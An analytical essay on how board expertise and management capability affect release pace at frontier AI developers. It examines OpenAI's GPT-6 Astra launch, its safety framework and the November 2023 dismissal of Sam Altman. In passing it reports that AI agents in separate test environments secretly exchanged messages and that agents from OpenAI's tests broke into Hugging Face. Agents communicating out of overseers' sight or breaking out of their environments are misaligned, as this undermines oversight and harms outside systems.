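# Board Expertise, Management Capability and the Pace of Product Release at Advanced AI Developers

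## What boards and senior managers decide at an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains and releases AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each has a board of directors, which meets periodically and is accountable for the company as a whole, and executives, who run it day to day. Critics have questioned whether the directors know enough for the job and whether the executives can manage organisations whose products carry this much risk. Most of this criticism concerns safety, but some concerns how quickly the companies release products. A poorly governed or unsettled company might delay its products, rush them, or release them at about the same time as it would have anyway.

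### Directors and executives

A board decides a small number of major matters. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what directors usually do at start-ups funded by venture capital: they hire and fire senior management, approve budgets and pay, and give guidance on long-term questions such as whether to sell the company. The investors generally insist on board seats because these reduce the risk of their investment, and with enough seats they can steer the company. Directors also oversee risk. They must make sure that someone is looking for dangers and will report the results to them, but they do not have to find the dangers themselves.

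Some AI developers have changed the ordinary arrangement. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit appoints those directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this condition when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, considers it the most important concession they won.

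Executives do nearly everything else. They choose which models to train, hire and assign staff, and set launch dates, and good executives notice early when something is going wrong. Some of the managers under them have jobs with few close equivalents in other industries. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, the duties included working out how a model could contribute to severe harm, testing its capabilities and setting risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It is a little unclear from outside who does this work now. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had spread it across existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the preparedness team and told TNW that its research leaders for the different risks all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). On either account,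 managers run the tests, and directors see the results only after other people have summarised them.

The weak point in most boards' position is that directors, who are usually part-time, learn about the company mainly from reports by the managers they are supposed to be checking. A board can also demand documents, employees can raise concerns, and many large companies have an internal audit unit that reports to the board independently of management. But none of these helps much with a fact whose importance nobody has recognised. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, although each was working on a separate task in its own test environment. According to Not For Private Gain, the staff did not understand at the time what this meant. In July agents from OpenAI's tests broke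 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is not publicly known whether any director had heard about the messages.

### From training to general access

The break-in also affected GPT-6 Astra, the model that best illustrates how a release works, which OpenAI launched on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set the rules for the model. It is the company's safety framework, a published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards required before release. It has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a model needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development.

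Executives first decide what to train and how much computing power to use, and they can also stop training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Staff well below executive level can also halt work. When automated monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

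OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, six days before the launch. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large runs it held back longest were for future versions of the model, so any delay from that hold affected a later product. An outsider who knew only the dates could easily conclude that the hold had delayed the launch.

Testing overlaps with training. Every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests before release, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members of this internal group for one-year terms. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, which takes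 time. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and had concluded by September 1 that it was. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

A company's own staff use a model before the public does. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new check that OpenAI imposed at this point. Astra had to pass an evaluation of whether it behaved as intended before employees could work with it. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company for writing code. Failure at this stage would have delayed every later step.

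The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower launch. The *Preparedness Framework* says the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group cannot block anything by itself. The chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and may decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can review the decision and request information, and the board can reverse the decision. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that its requests for more data had delayed models.

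In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to put in writing why it considers the risk acceptable. Somebody still has to judge what is acceptable. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the 2025 policy called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified what adequate safeguards would be, and OpenAI expected to update the policy before it had such a model. Not For Private Gain object that OpenAI classed Astra as Critical without having done so, and improvised the safeguards as it went along. OpenAI answers that the safeguards it built sufficiently reduce the risk. Either way, Astra's launch date depended much more on what people inside the company thought was enough than on a standard fixed beforehand.

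OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and paying customers and software developers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Access can narrow again after launch. Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that, about a week later, demand for Astra was straining OpenAI's computing capacity so badly that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

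### What "badly governed" can mean

Criticism of a company's governance may refer to different faults, such as a lack of expertise or independence on its board. Board expertise is what the directors know, for example about AI safety, security, finance or running a large organisation. A director is independent if they are not an employee and have no tie to the company that could compromise their judgement. Many people would want a new director to have experience of running a company, but a director who has it may be less independent. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's boards after the restructuring, both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain describes as a possible conflict of interest.

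Expertise and independence count for little if a director lacks legal power. An expert, entirely independent director can still be unable to stop a launch, because the company's charter gives control to others or because the board learns of the decision afterwards.

Even a very good board cannot replace skilled management, because it can order stronger safeguards but cannot build them. In August 2026, a significant number of OpenAI's research workloads sat idle until staff could move them to more secure systems, with safety work first in the queue. The directors could not have sped up the move by voting, because its pace depended on engineering, planning and staffing.

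Leadership instability, the unplanned or frequent replacement of directors, chief executives or senior managers, is a separate issue. OpenAI changed its chief executive three times within five days in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, appointed two interim successors in turn and then took Altman back. The changes raised serious questions about the company's governance, as Fan and Nguyen write. But instability is not by itself a sign of weak governance. A board that dismisses its chief executive on the day it discovers serious misconduct may cause turmoil by doing its job properly. Governance can also be weak under stable leadership, for example when the same people run a company for a decade and the directors never ask to see a test result.

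### Release pace and the causes of delay

Release pace means how quickly products reach users. One way to measure it is to compare the planned release date with the actual one, which requires knowing the planned date. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but it did not give the original date, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay in days. The time between releases is easier to find out, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to governance. In 2025, for example, OpenAI explained that it could release better models more often because advances in reasoning had made new capabilities possible with less training. Both measures also depend on which release date is used, since Astra reached selected organisations before it reached ordinary subscribers.

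A release can slip because turmoil, departures or an incident took up the people or systems it needed. A board, committee or manager may also hold it back on purpose after judging the product not ready or not safe. Or a government, court or regulator may require or request the delay.

| Days | What happened | Cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | The head of testing and four engineers resign, and the tests wait for replacements | Disruption | 10 days |
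| 10 to 28 | The chief executive holds the launch while engineers strengthen weak safeguards | Decision | 18 days |
| 28 to 35 | A government agency asks for a week to examine the model | Outside | 7 days |
| 35 to 40 | The company waits for enough servers | None of these | 5 days |

Even someone with the company's full records could divide the 40 days differently. If a team at full strength would have fixed the safeguards in 10 days instead of 18, then eight of the days counted under "decision" belong to the resignations, and disruption accounts for 18 days and the decision for 10. If the agency had examined the model while the engineers were still working, the launch would have come on day 33 and the government's request would have added no delay. And if the servers were never going to be available before day 40, then the resignations, the safety decision and the government request together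 did not delay the launch at all.

The categories also overlap in real cases. When OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, the incident had taken up its people and systems, and its managers had also chosen to stop. I would not expect more careful definitions to let us attribute such a pause wholly to one cause.

Outsiders normally see only that a release is late and how the company explains it. A company would much rather attribute a delay to extra care than to the resignation of its testers, and it may never disclose a failed training run or a persistent software fault. Competition can move a release date in either direction, most obviously when a company launches early to beat a rival. It can also change the safety requirements. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable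 safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

An on-time launch is no easier to interpret. In the hypothetical case, the engineers who resigned might have been the only ones who would have noticed that the safeguards were weak. Without them, the company might have launched on day 0, in which case the disruption would have sped up the release.

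To attribute a delay with any confidence, a researcher would want a dated plan from before the trouble began, a record of who ordered each hold and when, and an estimate of how long the same company takes when nothing is wrong. Outsiders can sometimes estimate that usual time from past release dates. Plans and orders mostly stay inside the company unless a lawsuit reveals some of them, as with Kolter's testimony.

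## The argument for experienced directors and skilled managers, and the objections to it

People who want more experienced boards at AI companies tend to make several claims at once, and most of them defend only some. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. The decisions are technical and the stakes are high. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives a strong version. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years.
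2. Directors who cannot question management depend on what it tells them. Shapira and Nili (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, a study of US boards, make this point about companies in general. Without relevant skills or experience, they write, even a highly motivated director has trouble asking the right questions and making sense of the answers.
3. Inexperienced boards mishandle crises. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, a business-school commentary on OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023, partly blames a board with limited experience and too few people who understood a partner the size of Microsoft. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, faulted the directors for giving little thought to a successor.
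4. Poor management causes rework, departures and incidents. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* (2026), Robert Maciejko and three co-authors describe companies that deploy AI before their controls and data are ready, and then suffer data breaches and regulatory action. Fan and Nguyen report that safety researchers left OpenAI in May 2024 because they believed the company had repeatedly failed to address their concerns.
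5. Weak governance therefore makes a company both less safe and less reliable at delivering products. Maciejko and his co-authors come closest to this conclusion. In Egon Zehnder's *Power Steering, Not a Brake*, a summary on the website of the search firm where one of them works, they call good governance "the steering system that lets boards move faster".

The conclusion covers both safety and reliable delivery, which can conflict. A director who understands a test report may hold back a model that a less informed colleague would have approved, which is good for safety but delays the launch. So the need for directors who can question management mostly supports the claim about safety. The claim about reliable delivery depends on crises and bad management causing delays, and supporters' evidence for this is mostly examples and professional experience.

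A director's knowledge also has to affect some decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to stop a system. They call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 developers and found that only three provided for oversight by a board-level risk committee. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on this point and Anthropic 25%. The other nine scored 10% or less. The scores cover only documents, so a board with a poor score may still oversee risk informally, but most of these policies gave even an expert director very little to do in a release.

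### Which expertise, and how much of it exists

Supporters of the argument disagree about what expertise directors should have. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a board committee of three independent directors who are AI safety experts. INSEAD Knowledge called for prominent corporate leaders. Other candidates are specialists in cybersecurity or risk management, and people who know public policy. OpenAI's earlier boards included Will Hurd, a former congressman, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University policy centre.

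Few sitting directors know much about AI of any kind. MSCI, which sells stock indexes and research to investors, had OpenAI's GPT-4 model read the biographies of 24,035 directors who sat on the boards of companies in its global ACWI index on March 25, 2024. The model classified 2.4% of them as having direct AI expertise, meaning expertise in developing and applying AI. Professional experience in machine learning or an advanced degree in computational linguistics would qualify. Risk management, the rarest skill that MSCI normally tracks, was more common, at 3.8%. About one company in five had a direct AI expert on its board, while 97% had a financial expert.

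GPT-4 could count only what the biographies mentioned. The sample leaves out the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private at the time, and the many researchers who have never sat on any board. Someone can also meet MSCI's definition without knowing how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The estimate is much better evidence of a small recruiting pool than of ignorance at the leading AI developers. Technology companies had the most direct expertise, but they tied for the lowest share of boards with a director who knew about AI's risks and consequences from a field such as privacy or intellectual property law.

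A board that found one expert of each kind would have new problems. One nomination committee chair interviewed by Shapira and Nili doubted that a cybersecurity expert who had never helped run a company would be much use to the board overall. Directors with little common background also misunderstand each other more often, which slows decisions. When one director plainly knows far more than the rest about a subject, the others may stop asking questions about it. Shapira and Nili call this authority bias, and they cite the view that Enron's board missed the company's fraud partly because directors deferred to financially sophisticated colleagues.

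Suppose testers tell an AI developer that its model may be able to find unknown software flaws. A safety researcher on the board might want another month of tests, while a former chief executive might prefer to release the model now to a hundred vetted customers. Both positions are sensible, but they lead to different release dates.

The OpenAI board of 2023 shows how hard it is to judge whether a board has enough expertise. INSEAD Knowledge found it short of experience, while the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita thought that it may have had too many AI experts. According to Board Agenda, he wanted more "cognitive distance", the gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks, and suspected that the business people who replaced those directors also had too little of it. Both criticisms could be right, because the directors could have known a lot about AI and not much about governing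 a company. But a board would appoint quite different people depending on which problem it was trying to fix.

### Tallarita's objection

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, his analysis of the events at OpenAI, Tallarita (2023) accepts that the choice of directors matters but still expects boards to fail at the most important part of the job. He starts from the profit motive. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure gradually destroys a company's social mission, and Tallarita knows of no structure that reliably prevents it. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted a long way.

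Better drafting would not be enough to fix this. According to Matteo Gatti's review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Tallarita expects that a company whose charter completely stopped it from putting profit first would end up short of people and money, while others built the same technology. Its staff could take their knowledge to a company with no such charter. Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key colleagues in 2023, which would have amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Investors would also prefer to fund competitors that had left open the possibility of profit.

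Contracts cannot cover every event, so corporate governance gives somebody the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. Tallarita warns that this right is worth little if the AI system no longer responds to the people who hold it. None of these points depends on how much the directors know, because even a board of the world's best safety researchers would face the same investors and staff.

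Tallarita himself offers part of the reply. He thinks the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable. If a bad release would lose customers, a director who spots the fault can argue that fixing it protects profits. The objection is therefore strongest for dangers that are expensive to fix and that customers would never notice. Safety researchers can leave a reckless company too, although a few resignations are a much weaker threat than the loss of nearly everyone. Gatti is less hopeful about incentives, because companies still reward managers mainly for raising shareholder value, and attempts to pay them for social goals have not worked well.

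Since 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit has also gained clearer legal powers, but these may have limited effect. Christopher Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) quotes the law professor Ellen Aprill, who says of directors who sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### Conflicts of interest, slow supervision and founders

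The people who know frontier AI best often work for the companies that build it, invest in them, or are close to someone who does. OpenAI has lost directors to such conflicts of interest. According to Fan and Nguyen's history of its board, Holden Karnofsky left in 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, and Reid Hoffman left in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments. Two more directors left that year, one to run for president. INSEAD Knowledge counted three directors whom the board seemed unable to replace. So the search for well-connected experts helped produce the small board that its critics later called inexperienced.

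Shapira and Nili think that expertise need not reduce independence, because enough qualified people have no ties to any particular company's management. That is probably true in climate science or ordinary cybersecurity, but fewer people qualify in frontier AI, and an academic without industry ties may know less about the newest systems. A company can limit conflicts of interest through the role it gives an expert. According to Stokel-Walker, Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, serves only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano observes the company's board without a vote. These arrangements reduce one kind of conflict, but not those arising from friendships or past employment.

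Another objection is that close supervision slows useful work, and users go without the product while each check is done. Directors may also keep asking for more tests, because the public will blame them for a disaster but hardly anyone will blame them for the benefits lost to a delay.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that directors who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would stop licensing its ice cream in Israel. After boycotts, lawsuits and the loss of billions in market value, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell there in perpetuity, so the directors' decision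 guaranteed the sales it was meant to stop. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive.

Both cases complicate Tallarita's argument because the directors did not simply give way to profit, but they also support it because the directors acted and lost. They are weaker evidence against close supervision, since both disasters followed a single drastic decision, not overly close review of test reports. Routine supervision need not add much time if it runs alongside the engineering work. Some delays are also worthwhile, and treating every held release as a loss assumes that the model was ready.

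Some people would rather leave the decisions to founders, who know the technology, can decide without waiting for a meeting, and often have the loyalty of the staff. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman and signed a letter telling the directors that they were not competent to oversee the company. The letter can support the claim that inexperienced boards mishandle crises, but also, equally well, the view that a board should leave a successful founder alone.

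Founders do not always agree, however. INSEAD Knowledge describes the three founders on OpenAI's board as drifting apart until one helped to remove the other two, and it says that divisions among founders are nearly fatal to a board's work. Business Standard warns that boards come to see a star chief executive as indispensable. They then fail to prepare a successor, which makes the chief executive indispensable in fact. Relying on one person to make quick decisions can speed up ordinary launches but leave nobody to run the company in an emergency. It is also hard to know whether a company's speed is due to its founder or to a lucky choice of technology.

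### Whether only public law can do the job

INSEAD Knowledge not only criticises one board but doubts that any six people have the competence and variety of views to decide, for all of humanity, how fast powerful AI should develop. Tallarita wants "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear proliferation. The case for law is strongest where companies compete because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, each developer can slow only its own work. Even in a perfectly governed company, directors know when they vote that waiting may only let a worse-governed competitor take the market.

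The usual reply is that law and company governance serve different purposes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because a few firms lead the industry, the practices they adopt are likely to become a benchmark for the rest. Christiano thinks that an acceptable level of risk would need national and international coordination, but also that developers can do a lot on their own, including slowing down.

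Regulators also rely on people inside the company. If a regulator orders a model withdrawn, someone has to find every running copy and switch it off, and if it asks for test results, someone has to have run the right tests. Better law would therefore make capable managers more valuable. It would add less to the value of expert directors if the state took over the hardest decisions. The benchmark argument is the weakest of these replies, because competitors can copy a leading company's committees and job titles without copying anything that slows them down.

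### Does good governance speed up releases?

According to INSEAD Knowledge, good governance aims to reduce surprises. For release dates, the idea is that a fault found later takes more work to fix, because other work has come to depend on the faulty part. A competent manager or an inquisitive director finds the fault early, so the launch goes ahead on time.

This saves time only if serious faults are common enough. Suppose a review adds 5 days to every release. Without the review, one release in five has a serious fault that turns up just before launch and delays it by 40 days. With the review, staff always catch the fault early and fix it in 10 days. The average delay is then 8 days without the review (a fifth of 40) and 7 days with it (5 plus a fifth of 10). But if only one release in ten has a serious fault, the averages are 4 days without the review and 6 with it. In general, if the review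 adds *c* days, a share *p* of releases have a serious fault, and a fault takes *L* days to fix late or *E* days to fix early, the review saves time on average only when *p*(*L* − *E*) is greater than *c*. With these invented numbers, more than one release in six must have a serious fault.

Even when the review saves time on average, it slows most launches. In the first example, four releases out of five come out 5 days later than they would have without it, and the fifth comes out 25 days earlier. Staff will remember the four delays. The review does make the company's release dates more predictable, which may matter more to customers than the average release time.

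The calculation also assumes that the fault would have stopped the launch anyway. That is true of a model that keeps crashing, but a model that gives attackers a new weapon may launch on schedule if nobody has tested for it. In that case, good governance can only delay the release, however much harm it prevents. So the claim that governance makes companies faster fits ordinary engineering faults much better than it fits the dangers that safety specialists would join a board to find.

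Most of those who say that governance speeds companies up have a commercial interest in the claim. Egon Zehnder advises boards and finds directors for them. Maciejko, who co-wrote *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, founded an institute that educates boards about AI, and one of his co-authors helps to lead Egon Zehnder's AI practice in the United States. NACD, an association for company directors, complains that inventors let the "grown-ups" into the room only for a sale or in a crisis. They may all be right, but *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* relies largely on its authors' own advisory work and on surveys of directors. Two-thirds of directors told the accounting firm EY in 2025 that their boards knew too little about AI, and in a 2026 report from the Conference Board, a business research group, only 23% described themselves as fluent in it. These directors come from companies in general, most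 of which use AI but do not develop it. Their answers are evidence that directors lack knowledge, but not that this lack delayed a launch.

Academic work is more cautious. Shapira and Nili note that studies have repeatedly found that boards with a wider mix of skills do not perform better, though they also cite studies suggesting that such boards do. INSEAD Knowledge conceded that it was too early to analyze OpenAI's crisis in detail because reliable data was lacking.

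In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw the agents' messages but did not understand them, which is a real example of a late surprise. A more alert manager might have prevented the training pause that followed. It is much less clear that a more experienced director would have, because the staff did not know there was anything to report. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. Those figures would at least give outsiders an idea of how much time the reviews add.

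### What each side expects of release dates

These disagreements lead to different expectations about when products come out. Few of the writers predict dates, so the table gives what their views imply.

| View | What should happen to releases | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced directors and capable managers help | Turmoil and departures lead to missed dates, and well-run companies have fewer long, late delays | Repeated turmoil with no slippage |
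| Profit outweighs board design | A profitable model comes out on schedule whoever sits on the board | A board holds back a profitable model for weeks and keeps its power |
| Close supervision slows useful work | Stronger oversight means longer gaps between releases, with no fewer incidents | Oversight grows and releases keep their pace |
| Founders decide better and faster | Companies under a founder's firm control release more often and keep to their dates | Such a company keeps missing dates because of poor management |
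| Only public law can do the job | The longest delays come from governments, and voluntary ones end when a competitor launches | A company holds a model for a long time while competitors launch |

A commentary from IMD, a Swiss business school, made a bolder forecast after the events at OpenAI in November 2023. It assumed the directors had wanted to slow development and predicted that their failure would probably speed it up, because anyone with serious worries about safety would now struggle to get a hearing. If that is right, releases should come more quickly after a board tries to assert itself and fails. The forecast is hard to test, since OpenAI might have sped up anyway as its methods improved and competitors caught up.

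An on-time launch during a leadership crisis counts against the claim that turmoil disrupts delivery, but it fits more than one other view. Tallarita would expect it, and it could also happen because the people who would have asked for a delay had left. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing who could have objected to the launch, whether they were still at the company, and what happened to the product afterwards.

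## OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023

In mid-November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. OpenAI (2023) listed the other three as independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. None of the independent directors held shares in OpenAI.

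These directors knew a fair amount about AI, but none of the jobs OpenAI listed for them was in law, finance or risk management. The board had also not replaced the three directors who left earlier that year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering for at least a year whether to propose Altman's removal. He had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures brought that about. If removing a chief executive took only a simple majority, four votes were enough on a board of six but would not have been on a board of nine.

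The remaining directors did not get on very well either. In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

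### The five days

The board voted to dismiss Altman on Thursday, November 16, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. It announced the decision on Friday. The directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said they anticipated "a seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay and report to Murati, but he resigned that afternoon.

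Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning. It said publicly that day that it remained committed to Murati and her team, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Fortune (2026), covering the later trial, described a private text exchange in which Altman asked Murati whether matters were moving in a good or bad direction. She replied, "Sam this is very bad."

Hagey reported that at one meeting, OpenAI's executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain Altman's dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. Sutskever remembered executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this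 was not such a case.

The directors considered a merger with Anthropic that would have put its leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that the proposal came up that Saturday or Sunday, but did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed it, and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela joined a call about it, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

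Murati, who had replaced Altman, was meanwhile trying to rehire him. The board turned to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, after a former chief executive of GitHub reportedly declined the job, according to a running timeline in Search Engine Journal (2023). Late on Sunday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team. On Monday, about 700 employees threatened in a letter to leave OpenAI, Fortune (2023) reported. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter.

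On November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman formally returned on November 29, when he and Taylor also announced in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman did not regain his own board seat until March 2024, after an outside review.

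### What the directors say management kept from them

According to Toner, the board could not do its job because Altman controlled what it knew. In a 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said he had withheld information for years, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner also said he had given them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

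The most specific example concerns GPT-4. Hagey reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to the model. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. If this is accurate, the directors wrongly believed that the committee had approved two of the additions. Expertise in AI would not have revealed this to a director relying on Altman's account, who would have had to ask the committee.

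The ChatGPT example is better documented, but it may be less serious. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about the launch happening without any communication to the directors. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, and it was his lawsuit that led to the testimony, but her account agrees with Toner's. In Altman's favour, OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and a manager could honestly have thought it too minor for the board. Toner was not surprised, and said in testimony reported by Robertson, Lopatto and Field that she was used to the board not being very informed.

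McCauley testified about trust in general. According to Piedmont Exedra's trial coverage, she described resistance to oversight, lies, and repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Murati testified that Altman had said opposite things to different people and had at times deceived her. But she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

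Altman denied trying to deceive anyone. He told the jury that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). A misunderstanding may explain why nobody mentioned a launch to the board, but it is harder to see how it explains the two approvals, unless Altman had been misinformed himself.

### How the directors handled it

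Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that the dismissal was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He thought a director should have contacted him first. He asked the directors for specific reasons but could not get clear answers, and he suspected that jealousy had played some part. Nadella had an interest in saying this, since Microsoft was a defendant and had invested $13 billion. Sutskever's criticism is harder to discount because he was partly criticising himself. He testified that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

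His testimony also gave an example of the inexperience. He had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. The memo also alleged that a previous employer had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, a colleague, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not speak to several other people named in the memo, and he told a lawyer who asked why that it had not occurred to him.

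One of the memo's unchecked claims concerned a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, had to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever admitted under oath that he did not know whether it had gone through that review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew, but only from what others had told him. The claim should therefore carry much less weight than the story of the three GPT-4 additions, which rests on something Toner found out for herself.

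The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal between December 2023 and March 2024, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. According to the summary, the directors' public statement had accurately given their reasons, and they had acted within their broad discretion. But they had acted hurriedly, without giving notice to the people most affected, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

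The summary confirms that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, but it does not cover whether their distrust was justified. WilmerHale also found that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is compatible with Toner's account, because a director can object to false reports about safety checks without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The finding also undercuts IMD's forecast, which assumed that the directors had wanted to slow development.

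WilmerHale reported to a committee of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. In texts produced at the trial, Altman and Nadella discussed who the new directors should be. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, but Zilis objected that the firm had never told the public what really happened. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed, for example, the GPT-4 approvals.

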